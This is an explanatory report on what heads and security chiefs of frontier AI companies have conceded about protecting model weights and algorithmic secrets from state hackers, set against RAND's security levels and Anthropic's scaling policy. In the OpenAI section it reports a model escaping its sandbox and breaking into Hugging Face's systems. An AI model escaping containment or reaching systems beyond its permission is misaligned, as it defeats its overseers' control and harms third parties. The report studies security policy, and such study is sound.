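# What the heads of frontier AI companies say about the limits of their own security

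## What an AI company has to protect, and from whom

Frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models that are among the most capable in the world. Since 2023, several of their chief executives and security chiefs have said publicly that their companies cannot reliably stop the most capable government hackers, that some of their most valuable research would fit in a few lines of code, and that they need help from governments. Some observers take these statements as honest reports of a limit, some think they serve the companies' interests, and others think the companies are choosing not to spend more on security and presenting that choice as a limit.

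Each reading depends on what the companies hold, who might want it, and how much protection would be enough. The attackers range from a hobbyist with $1,000 to a government operation with $1 billion.

### Model weights and algorithmic secrets

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, which costs very little compared with training it. RAND (2024), a non-profit research institute in California, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These figures are for models from 2023, but the gap between training and running costs explains why weights are worth stealing.

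A thief also escapes the developer's control. Developers monitor the requests that reach their online services and train their models to refuse dangerous ones. They cannot monitor a copy on the thief's own machines, and a little further training removes the refusals. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report, explained this on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an episode by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. The thief still needs computers, some expertise and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the weights do not always fully reveal, but Nevo considered these minor obstacles.

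Nevo said that whether a stolen model loses its value once the developer releases a better one depends on the worry. In a race between countries, the stolen copy loses value over time, though it might still save the thief years. If the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, a newer model elsewhere doesn't reduce that risk.

The weights of Meta's Llama leaked in 2023, and those of a model by the French company Mistral leaked in 2024. Neither leak provides much evidence about determined theft, because Meta was giving Llama to almost anyone who asked and Mistral's chief executive said the company had shared its model freely with customers.

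The defender's one advantage is the size of a frontier model's weights, which run to terabytes. Copying out one terabyte takes about 22 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second, and about three months if the hardware caps the flow at one megabit per second. A company therefore has a chance to notice the theft, or to make it impractically slow. Some of RAND's experts thought such caps extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to normal service.

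Algorithmic secrets don't have this advantage. These are unpublished methods that make training or running a model cheaper or better, such as a way of preparing data or a change to the training procedure that gets the same result from fewer chips. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report, points out that such knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of it on. More people also need this knowledge than need the weights. Many employees can work with a model through an interface that never shows them its weights, but a researcher trying to improve the training method has to know the method.

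Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method is useful only to a thief with the chips, data and skilled staff to build a model with it. A terrorist group would therefore get little from it, but a rival company or a government with its own AI programme could get a great deal. It could use the method in every model it trained afterwards, whereas stolen weights would give it only one model from a particular date. RAND warns that disclosure could erode a technological lead and, in some cases, lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden tampering with AI models, calls work on protecting secrets "significantly underdeveloped".

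In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, lists product plans, customer data and customers' identities among the other things companies have to guard. But the companies' leaders mostly talk about weights and algorithmic secrets, whose theft could shift the balance of power between countries.

### The attackers

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The lower classes include hobbyists and criminals. The first is roughly one person with limited training, a few days and up to $1,000. The second is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. The third is a group, such as a major criminal organization, with the equivalent of ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million.

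RAND also puts industrial spies in the third class, but rival companies can benefit from a competitor's work without a break-in. One way is to hire its staff. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* mentions a lawsuit in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accuses OpenAI of poaching its employees, and Brundage remarks that people change employers all the time and take secrets with them. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA said that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. A company could therefore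 lose a good deal this way even if its weights are secure, so a distillation campaign is poor evidence that anyone can steal them.

Insiders are employees or contractors who misuse legitimate access, either for their own ends or under outside pressure. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on tampered AI models, notes that insiders already have valid credentials and know the systems, so they don't need the elaborate intrusion that an outsider does. Its examples include a Google employee whom the US Justice Department charged with stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a conviction in that case.

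Nevo explained the difficulty with a calculation. If a chief executive gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% sure that each one won't leak them, the chance of a leak is nearly two-thirds (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), assuming their choices are independent. With ten people, it falls to about 18%. Rodriguez and Harris present the 98% as an invented figure for illustration, but the calculation shows why the number of people with access can matter more than how carefully a company picks them. Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted that number in the low tens, while others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary or unworkable.

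The top two classes cover state attackers, meaning operations that a government runs or backs. The fourth class covers ordinary state operations, which have about 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million, along with resources no criminal has, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. Most countries can do no better than this, while the most capable countries can run more than 100 such operations a year. The fifth class covers top-priority operations, which have around 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work, and up to $1 billion. Only a handful of operations by the strongest states belong in this class.

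Besides more money, states have far more zero-days than criminal groups do. These are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. RAND asked experts how likely a single operation would be to succeed with various methods against an average technology company with basic security. They gave a criminal group a 60–80% chance of finding and using an individual zero-day. For a ready supply of zero-days, they estimated 20–40% for the criminal group, 60–80% for an ordinary state operation and over 80% for a top-priority one. Governments can also use the law to obtain zero-days. Nevo cited Chinese rules that require researchers and firms with a presence in China to report the flaws they find to the state.

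A large stock of zero-days undermines the usual remedy of putting several defences one behind another. If each layer fails one time in ten, independently of the others, two layers both fail one time in a hundred, and four all fail one time in ten thousand. But an attacker who holds flaws in most of the products a company uses can breach several layers in the same operation, so the failures are no longer independent and the probabilities can't be multiplied this way.

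### The RAND security levels

The 2024 report matches each class of attacker with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication; basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices; compulsory outside security reviews |
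| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through a restricted software interface; a programme to detect insider threats |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state attackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; shielding of weights inside special hardware while the model runs |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; supervised access for everyone |

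A company at SL3 should withstand a disgruntled researcher or a well-funded gang, but protection against states begins only at SL4. An insider whom a foreign intelligence service has planted or recruited is part of a state operation, so a company that can stop an employee acting alone may not be able to stop that insider. RAND says that at SL4 a company can no longer trust software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points and must build the protections into specialised hardware, which may mean changing how it sets up its data centres. SL4 also raises the number of independent layers of security from two to four, and it slows and inconveniences staff more than any lower level.

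The same government may be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5, but at SL5 it wants the weights more badly. SL4 should stop most of what a leading state does routinely, and SL5 is for the few targets on which that state will spend without much restraint. The phrase "we cannot stop state attackers" can therefore describe a company that stops most state operations but would lose to an all-out effort, or one that would probably lose to a routine operation.

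RAND also defines its highest security level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. A system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of their operations.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" because companies could not buy what it requires and some of the equipment did not yet exist. RAND thought that reaching SL5 would probably take help from the national security community. It had deliberately left out measures that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so by its account the remaining work was development, some of which might take years. How much of that work a company could do by itself is open to argument.

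There are reasons to treat the scale with caution. Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Nevo rejected the first view because known breaches contradict it, and the second because states have failed to get some secrets they wanted. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, so the scale is partly based on the views of the people it would be used to judge. RAND also offered its lists of measures as rough benchmarks, not as a standard that a company could formally pass.

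The scale also covers only model weights. RAND's later report proposes a separate set of five levels for algorithmic secrets, and a company could do well on one scale and badly on the other. SL3 is also different from ASL-3, which is a set of safeguards in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) puts Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of a five-level scale.

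### Whose statements count

For judging the companies, an admission is a public statement in which a company or one of its leaders concedes a limit of the company's own security. It can come from a serving chief executive, founder, security chief or other senior staff member, or from the company itself in safety policies, risk reports and filings with regulators. General remarks that cybersecurity is hard and complaints about a competitor's defences do not count.

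Testimony by former employees does not count as an admission by the company either, even when it is detailed and well informed. The best-known case is *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. It names weights and algorithmic secrets as the two assets to protect and suggests that, if AI companies' security continues as it is, even North Korea could get hold of the weights. OpenAI has conceded nothing through this accusation. A serving security chief who said the same would have current knowledge of the systems and responsibility for them, and their employer would have to deal with the consequences. Former staff such as Aschenbrenner and Brundage may well be right, but their claims have to be judged on the evidence they offer, like any other outsider's.

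## What company heads and security chiefs have said, 2022 to 2026

Anthropic employs most of the serving leaders and staff who have publicly conceded a limit in their own company's security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the bluntest concession, saying in 2023 that a state would get Anthropic's model weights if stealing them was its top priority. Leaders at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also called for better security, but they have talked more about work to be done than about limits they have run into.

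### Anthropic, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Nova DasSarma, who worked on information security at Anthropic, gave an interview to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that nobody had a reliable way to stop a really advanced, well-funded adversary from stealing data. DasSarma answered, "I think that's kind of right." The exchange also appears in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025).

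DasSarma's example was an attack on iPhones through Apple's iMessage service that required no action from the phone's owner. The attackers exploited JBIG2, an old image compression method that let them define patterns freely enough to build logic gates. With enough gates, they built a working computer inside the software that opened the image and used it to deliver their code to the phone. A company could have protected itself by giving phones no access to anything, or by having no phones, but DasSarma thought either would be very hard for an organisation of any size. Simpler methods work more often. For example, an attacker might befriend an employee at a party, get into the building and plug in a USB stick. The employee doesn't need special access, so a security guard who uses the company's wifi would be enough.

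Wiblin asked whether companies should avoid training any model whose leak would be disastrous. DasSarma agreed that the difficulty of securing such models was a reason not to train them, but expected people to build them anyway. DasSarma therefore thought it worth developing tools to detect and interrupt theft, and treated the assumption that thieves will get valuable information as a useful way to think rather than a prediction.

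This was less than an admission, because DasSarma was describing computer security in general and was not one of Anthropic's executives. The podcast's staff, not DasSarma, wrote in 80,000 Hours' summary of the episode that the state of the art was "nowhere near good enough", the harshest phrase attached to the interview.

Amodei was much more specific in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a long Dwarkesh Podcast interview released on 8 August 2023 to an audience that mostly follows AI closely. Dwarkesh Patel asked whether Anthropic's security at the time could keep a dedicated state from getting the weights of Claude 2, the company's newest model. Amodei said it depended how dedicated the state was. He thought Anthropic's security was very high for a company of its size, then about 150 people. But if a state made the theft its top priority, he said, the answer was "No. They would succeed."

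Later in the interview, he said that Anthropic's security measures, which included requiring two keys for access to the weights, were not yet sufficient against a "super determined" state. He thought they would hold against most attacks, and against a less determined state. On the scale that RAND published the following year, he was claiming something like SL4 but not SL5. He also said that closing the gap might take new security research.

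Amodei said that one way to judge whether Anthropic's security was good enough was to ask how much a successful attack would cost. He credited the test to his head of security, who had previously worked on Google's Chrome browser. One of the company's goals was to make an attack cost more than it would cost the attacker to train its own model. "We're not there yet by the way," he added. He said that even meeting this goal would not guarantee security, because training a model takes talent as well as money, and a government without the talent might still prefer to steal. On the other hand, an attack carries diplomatic risks and uses up scarce resources, in addition to the money spent.

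Patel suggested that models like GPT-4 and Claude 2 had cost about $100 million to train, and Amodei agreed that the order of magnitude was not wrong. If stealing Claude 2 had cost a little over $100 million, Anthropic would have met its goal. An ordinary state operation with RAND's budget of $10 million could not have afforded the theft, but a top-priority operation with $1 billion could have paid for it several times over.

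As training gets more expensive, the goal gets harder to meet, even if attackers get no stronger. Patel asked about $10 billion training runs within two or three years. A $2 billion attack on such a model would exceed RAND's largest attack budget but still cost only a fifth as much as training. The goal also assumes that the thief could train a model instead of stealing one. A state that can't get enough advanced chips can't train a frontier model at any price, so the weights are worth more to it than they cost to make.

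When Patel asked about secrets other than weights, Amodei described Anthropic's algorithmic secrets, which the company calls compute multipliers. He said some were "like a one line equation", or, as he later put it, "a few lines of code", and others were more complicated. Anthropic had spent the previous few months limiting knowledge of each multiplier to the people who needed it. As a result, very few people could leak all of them, though a larger number could leak one. He compared this to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work. If everyone in a company of 1,000 people knew every secret, he said, he could guarantee that the company had both a leaker and a spy.

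He was less sure here than he was about weights. He thought the new rules made a leak harder but would not rule one out. He did not say whether a state could get the multipliers, so his "They would succeed" applies only to the weights.

Near the end, Patel objected that plenty of technology companies seem to get by with ordinary security. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, still had its bitcoin, he said, and nobody had leaked his Gmail. Amodei replied that thieves may have taken a good deal without anyone noticing, and pointed to the recent theft of US officials' emails from accounts that Microsoft ran. He thought that when something is valuable enough, someone goes after it and gets it. One successful theft is weak evidence for such a general rule, since failed attempts seldom make the news. But Amodei's claim about his own company doesn't depend on the rule, because he knew Anthropic's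 defences, which few listeners did.

Amodei also explained why such statements are rare. Companies can compete in public over safety research and use it to attract staff, but they have to do much of their security work quietly, and outsiders mostly hear about it when it fails.

Jason Clinton, the former Chrome engineer, joined Anthropic as its first chief information security officer in April 2023 after more than a decade at Google, according to his Databricks speaker biography. He is now the deputy. Around the end of 2023, he told a VentureBeat reporter that he spent almost half his time "thinking about protecting that one file", meaning Claude's weights (*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*). He worried less about losing intellectual property than about criminals, terrorists or a well-funded state getting the file.

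Clinton described the work of defending Anthropic but did not say whether it would succeed. He complained of a shortage of qualified security engineers and said that experts in AI security did not exist, so he hired good engineers who could learn fast. He expected attackers to find flaws so much more easily that within a year or two companies would be fixing software every day, instead of on Microsoft's monthly schedule. He also had to avoid slowing down Anthropic's researchers. The article's overall assessment comes from an outsider, RAND's Nevo, who said the industry was not on track to protect its model weights from the attackers who would want them in a few years.

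In a talk entitled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security staff recalled that Clinton's team had grown from two people working part-time to a few dozen in about two years, and was due to double again soon. That suggests Amodei's 2023 concession reflected how new the team was as well as how hard the problem was.

Nick Joseph, who led the training of Anthropic's models, discussed the consequences in 2024, also with Wiblin. Wiblin described a future in which Anthropic has a model that it must protect from the best state hackers but cannot. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would then require it to keep the model on a disk connected to nothing and not to train anything more capable, while less careful rivals carried on. Wiblin asked whether the company would have to choose between taking the risk and becoming irrelevant.

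"I think you can never get to zero risk," Joseph said in the interview, which 80,000 Hours excerpted. He expected Anthropic to balance security against productivity rather than insist on removing all risk. With the most extreme security, only one person would have access to the model, or the company might be unable to train it at all. He treated that possibility as a commercial risk like any other, which the policy had created on purpose by tying the company's success to its safeguards.

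Joseph conceded, as Amodei had not, that some risk of theft would remain under any policy Anthropic was likely to adopt, and that the amount would depend partly on how much inconvenience the company would accept. Wiblin, not Joseph, said that governments had to step in, arguing that neither Anthropic nor all the AI companies together could solve the problem. Joseph answered "Yeah" and then described himself as perhaps more optimistic, because he thought the case for a pause would become much clearer once a model was plainly dangerous.

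### Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Amodei spoke to Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology policy. The security website Lawfare carried the episode on 5 February as *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model close in performance to the best American ones, and Amodei was arguing for tighter limits on selling AI chips to China.

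In the ChinaTalk interview, Schneider reminded Amodei of what he had told Patel and asked what would happen to the leading companies' advantage once AI became the most important thing on the planet. Amodei thought the United States could be two years ahead at most. He had said earlier in the conversation that a country with a two-year lead could spend perhaps six months of it making its own models safe. Theft would reduce that margin. Keeping states from stealing the most powerful models for two years would be "quite challenging. But it's possible," he said. The companies would need help from the US government's counterintelligence services and from the models themselves, which he expected to become good at cyber defence.

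This is more hopeful than his 2023 answer, but Patel had asked then about the security Anthropic had at the time, while Amodei was now talking about what companies could achieve with a government's support. He did not take back the earlier answer, and in one respect he conceded more, saying that Anthropic was then at ASL-2, the second of the numbered safeguard levels in its policy. He called that level strong but relatively ordinary for a technology company. ASL-3 was meant to stop strong attackers who do not work for a state, and ASL-4 and ASL-5 were meant to stop states.

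By that account, Anthropic in early 2025 had not yet moved to the level meant to stop a well-organised criminal group, although Amodei had thought eighteen months earlier that its measures would stop a moderately determined state. He didn't explain the difference. He may have been too confident in 2023, or the levels may reflect what Anthropic is prepared to vouch for, which could be much less than what it expects to withstand.

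Schneider doubted that the government would be much help, because it had failed to protect the emails of Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, and Chinese hackers could listen in on American phone calls. He then rephrased his question, asking how much unwritten know-how a company like DeepSeek would need to make use of stolen weights. Amodei did not address the government's record, but said that running a stolen model would not be very difficult. Using it to develop the next model would be substantially harder, he said, because its makers had optimised it for their own machines.

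In 2026 Amodei moved from describing the problem to proposing rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay addressed largely to policymakers. It came out after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose ability to break into computer systems had alarmed governments. Amodei proposes an American regime for AI modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Companies' duties would include meeting strong standards for protecting weights and regularly trying to break into their own systems. He writes that companies "should work with the government to defend against major threat actors".

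He presents this as a duty for every company that builds advanced AI and doesn't say whether Anthropic could stop such an attacker today. The essay also doesn't mention that he had once answered that question with a flat no. His next public intervention, on 27 July 2026, was less directly about the companies' own security. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation.

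### OpenAI

*Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat* (Ma, 2024) reports that OpenAI's chief executive described a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024. Altman warned that the American lead was "far from guaranteed", because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up. He listed four things for a US-led coalition to do, and the first was to develop robust security measures to keep its lead. The others were to build more data centres and power plants, set clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and establish international norms for AI.

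Altman thus put security first on his list without conceding anything about OpenAI's own security. He wanted to protect the lead of a group of countries, and he wrote about what they should build. OpenAI had recently appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the National Security Agency, to its board's new safety and security committee. A search found no statement by Altman that a state could steal OpenAI's weights or secrets. This is only weak evidence that he has never made one, because such remarks tend to appear in the middle of long interviews, as Amodei's did.

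OpenAI's silence is also weak evidence about the state of its defences. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, someone broke into an online forum where the company's employees discussed its technology. Managers told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to have no ties to a government. One can defend that decision, but it meant that OpenAI knew of a weakness for more than a year before outsiders did.

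The closest thing to a concession by one of OpenAI's leaders concerns a break-in by one of the company's models rather than theft. In the summer of 2026, the model got out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, Stratechery questioned OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, about the incident in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which is written for people in the technology business. The interviewer said OpenAI did not seem to have been particularly concerned about cybersecurity and asked why it had not tested its sandbox earlier.

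Brockman replied that there had been a sandbox and the AI had done "very creative things" to escape it. OpenAI had since moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing the company, and had set its new model, Astra, to find holes in OpenAI's systems and help fix them. He acknowledged a cultural and operational change, with "much higher standards" for how the company sets its policies. On the timing, he said that a few months earlier the models would have been much less capable and the work would have progressed much less.

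He was admitting that OpenAI had to do better, but he did not say whether it could stop a state. A model getting out is also weak evidence that a thief could get in and copy terabytes of weights unnoticed, although both depend on how well a company isolates its machines. Brockman quoted a common saying in the field that offence is a technology problem and defence a political one, because a defender has to persuade executives and colleagues before anything changes. He said defenders needed willpower. In 2023, by contrast, Amodei had talked about research that nobody had yet done.

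### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Patel also interviewed Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2024, and asked how he thought about securing the weights against foreign agents and other rogue actors. Hassabis said that DeepMind sits behind Google's defences, which he considered the best of any company in the world, and has further protections of its own around its code. "So I feel pretty good about that," he said. He added that one could never be complacent, and that in the next three to five years DeepMind would also want air gaps, meaning machines with no connection to outside networks.

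Patel guessed that dozens to hundreds of researchers could access the weights, and he pressed Hassabis about the number. Hassabis said that only people who needed access had it, and that one had to balance security against collaboration and speed. He said the risk to systems of this kind was still at an early stage, and that access would need to be reconsidered as they became more powerful.

Hassabis's and Amodei's answers are compatible, though they seem to conflict. A company can have the best defences of any company and still be unable to keep out a top state attacker, and RAND judged in the same year that no company could yet reach SL5. The air gaps that Hassabis wanted for later resemble the isolated network that SL5 calls for. Patel had also asked them different questions. He asked Amodei whether his security would hold, which invites a yes or a no, and asked Hassabis how he thought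 about the problem. Hassabis could still have said that a determined state would get through, but he chose to talk about the strength of Google's defences. He may have had better grounds for confidence than Amodei, whose company had 150 people.

By 2026 Hassabis, like Amodei, was talking about regulation. In July he proposed an American watchdog, funded by the industry and overseen by the government, to which companies would submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) quotes him calling recent AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots" and predicting that similar capabilities could reach open models, which anyone can download, within 18 months. He also described the US government's export-control order a month earlier, which had frozen the release of Anthropic's strongest models, as a wake-up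 call. In the interview he was concerned with what models might do once people have them, and Axios' account does not mention the security of DeepMind's own weights.

On 3 March 2024 Elon Musk, who heads xAI, said of OpenAI: "It would certainly be easy for a state actor to steal their IP." He was responding to a quarrel between the investor Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI. Andreessen had called American AI companies the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" and written that the government must therefore nationalise OpenAI. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, explains that Andreessen was mocking people who want to keep AI research closed and didn't mean what he wrote. Musk had helped to found OpenAI but was suing it at the time, so he had a reason to think badly of it. He may have been right, but he was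 talking about a competitor and conceded nothing about xAI.

Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so it does not need to guard those weights. In a 2024 letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the likelihood of theft as an argument for open models. In July 2026 he presented wide access to AI as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, Axios reports. Meta does keep some weights private, and VentureBeat reports that it has promised that only staff whose jobs require it will have access to the weights of its unreleased frontier models.

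### The statements compared

The table leaves out Musk's remarks, which were about a rival, and the July 2026 policy proposals, which were not about the companies' own security.

| Speaker and date | Venue and audience | Asset and attacker | How far the concession goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DasSarma (Anthropic), 2022 | 80,000 Hours; people choosing careers that do good | Data in general; well-funded attackers | No reliable defence exists; nothing specific to Anthropic |
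| Amodei (Anthropic), August 2023 | Dwarkesh Podcast; people who follow AI closely | Weights; a state with theft as its top priority | Cannot stop it |
| Clinton (Anthropic), about December 2023 | VentureBeat; technology managers | Weights; criminals, terrorists and states | None; describes effort and a shortage of staff |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind), early 2024 | Dwarkesh Podcast; people who follow AI closely | Weights; rogue states and others | None; feels "pretty good" but must keep improving |
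| Altman (OpenAI), July 2024 | Washington Post, via Ma; general readers and officials | The US-led coalition's lead; authoritarian governments | None; security is a goal |
| Joseph (Anthropic), 2024 | 80,000 Hours; people choosing careers that do good | Weights; the best state hackers | Some risk will remain; might have to stop training |
| Amodei, February 2025 | ChinaTalk; people interested in China policy | Most powerful models; states | Can hold for two years, with government help |
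| Amodei, 2026 | Amodei's own website; policymakers | Weights; "major threat actors" | Companies should work with government; no verdict on Anthropic |
| Brockman (OpenAI), September 2026 | Stratechery; people in the technology business | Test environments; an escaping model | Must do better |

Six of the nine statements come from Anthropic, including every statement that a state might get the weights. This could mean that Anthropic is franker than its competitors, or that its security was worse, at least in 2023 when it was small. It also reflects who gets asked about security. Patel, Wiblin and Schneider all take the theft of AI models seriously and put long, well-informed questions to Anthropic's staff. Amodei made his starkest statement because Patel asked him directly about Claude 2, and no other leader in the table faced such a direct question about their company's current security.

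Amodei's wording about protecting model weights has softened, mostly because he was answering different questions. In 2023, he said "They would succeed" about what would happen if a state attacked at the time. In 2025, he said "it's possible" about what companies could manage with help. In 2026, he wrote about what companies ought to do and what the law should require. He never said that Anthropic had become able to stop a determined state, and his 2025 remarks about ASL-2 suggest that it had not.

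The audience changed over the same period. Amodei was bluntest with Patel's listeners. When he addressed people interested in China policy, he also asked for government help, and for policymakers he wrote a list of duties that applied equally to his competitors. Altman's article, for a newspaper read in Washington, is forward-looking like Amodei's essay. Much of the difference may come from the format, because an interviewer can insist on an answer about the present, while an essayist chooses the question. Since the bluntest statement is also one of the oldest, the record can't show whether Amodei grew more confident about Anthropic's security or more careful about how he described it.

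## What the companies concede in their policies, risk reports and filings

A chief executive's concessions in an interview depend a good deal on who is asking, but in a written policy the company chooses its own words, and readers can compare each version with the last. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the fullest example. Anthropic first published it in September 2023 and had reached the ninth version by July 2026. The policy is voluntary, so Anthropic can withdraw a promise at any time, but it would be hard to do so unnoticed.

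### What ASL-3 promises

Until 2026, if a model reached a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, the policy required Anthropic to have a corresponding set of safeguards in place before it released the model or trained a stronger one. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that could do this needed the ASL-3 safeguards, which have one standard for preventing misuse by customers and another for preventing theft of the weights.

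Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The requirement covered hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and broad government programmes that did not specifically target Anthropic. It excluded government programmes that did target the company, whether by devising a new kind of attack or by compromising an employee, and about ten non-state groups that had the resources of a state and could develop new attacks using zero-days.

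ASL-3 therefore never covered the attack that Patel asked Amodei about in 2023, in which a state makes the theft its top priority. Anthropic said this protection was unnecessary because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make these attackers meaningfully more dangerous. A government with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model whose main danger is that it helps amateurs. This is a reasonable argument about weapons, but it doesn't address the possibility that a state might also want stolen weights to catch up in AI.

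If Anthropic could not meet the security standard for a model that needed it, the policy required an interim measure that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If Anthropic could not do that either, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable. Anthropic expected the standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks.

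Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule that out. Anthropic wrote in its report on the safeguards that the first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect".

### Version 2.2 and the insiders

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025. On its website, Anthropic calls it a minor revision that amended a footnote. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" explicitly from the threats ASL-3 covers. The new footnote excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, which Anthropic defines as anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. ASL-3 still covers "basic" insiders, who have no standing access and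 cannot request temporary access.

The standard therefore doesn't cover the people best placed to steal the weights. If an engineer who worked on the servers that run Claude had stolen a copy to sell to a competitor, ASL-3 would have covered the theft in April 2025 but not in June. The 50 trusted employees in Nevo's calculation, who all have full access to the weights, would count as sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3 covers similar outside attackers but is stricter than ASL-3 on this point, because it is meant to withstand insiders.

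Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it first applied it, so it may have been unable to meet the old wording. Staff may also have just worked out what they could honestly vouch for. Both explanations could be true, and the documents don't show how much weight each deserves.

The footnote narrowed the standard Anthropic was willing to be judged by, but Anthropic could still defend against the people it left out. In October 2024, Anthropic had published plans to end standing access to the weights, grant temporary access only with another employee's approval, and plant fake weights as traps. Measures like these hinder dishonest engineers, including any the standard excludes.

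It's also unclear who counts as an insider. Anthropic runs its models partly on cloud companies' computers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay critical of the company, argues that weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies. According to the essay, that promise covers spies at the cloud companies themselves, and Anthropic is unlikely to be secure against them. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, responded in a note.

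Read literally, the new footnote might answer the essay, because a data-centre engineer who can get into the machines could count as a sophisticated insider. But then the exclusion would cover many people whom Anthropic neither hires nor supervises.

### Version 3.0: from requirement to recommendation

In version 2.2, Anthropic still promised at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop states from stealing the weights, for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. It also expected to need ASL-4 for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons. It never set out what ASL-4 would involve, but it described the safeguards in its policy as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

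The promise lasted nine more months, until Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. In that policy, the company separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do, and wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

| What the model can do | Security against theft in version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 | Recommendation to the industry in version 3.0 |
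|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help well-resourced teams make new and far deadlier ones | ASL-4 expected | At least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
| Dramatically speed up AI research | ASL-4 at minimum | Ambitious security research; full logging of AI development | Roughly SL4 |

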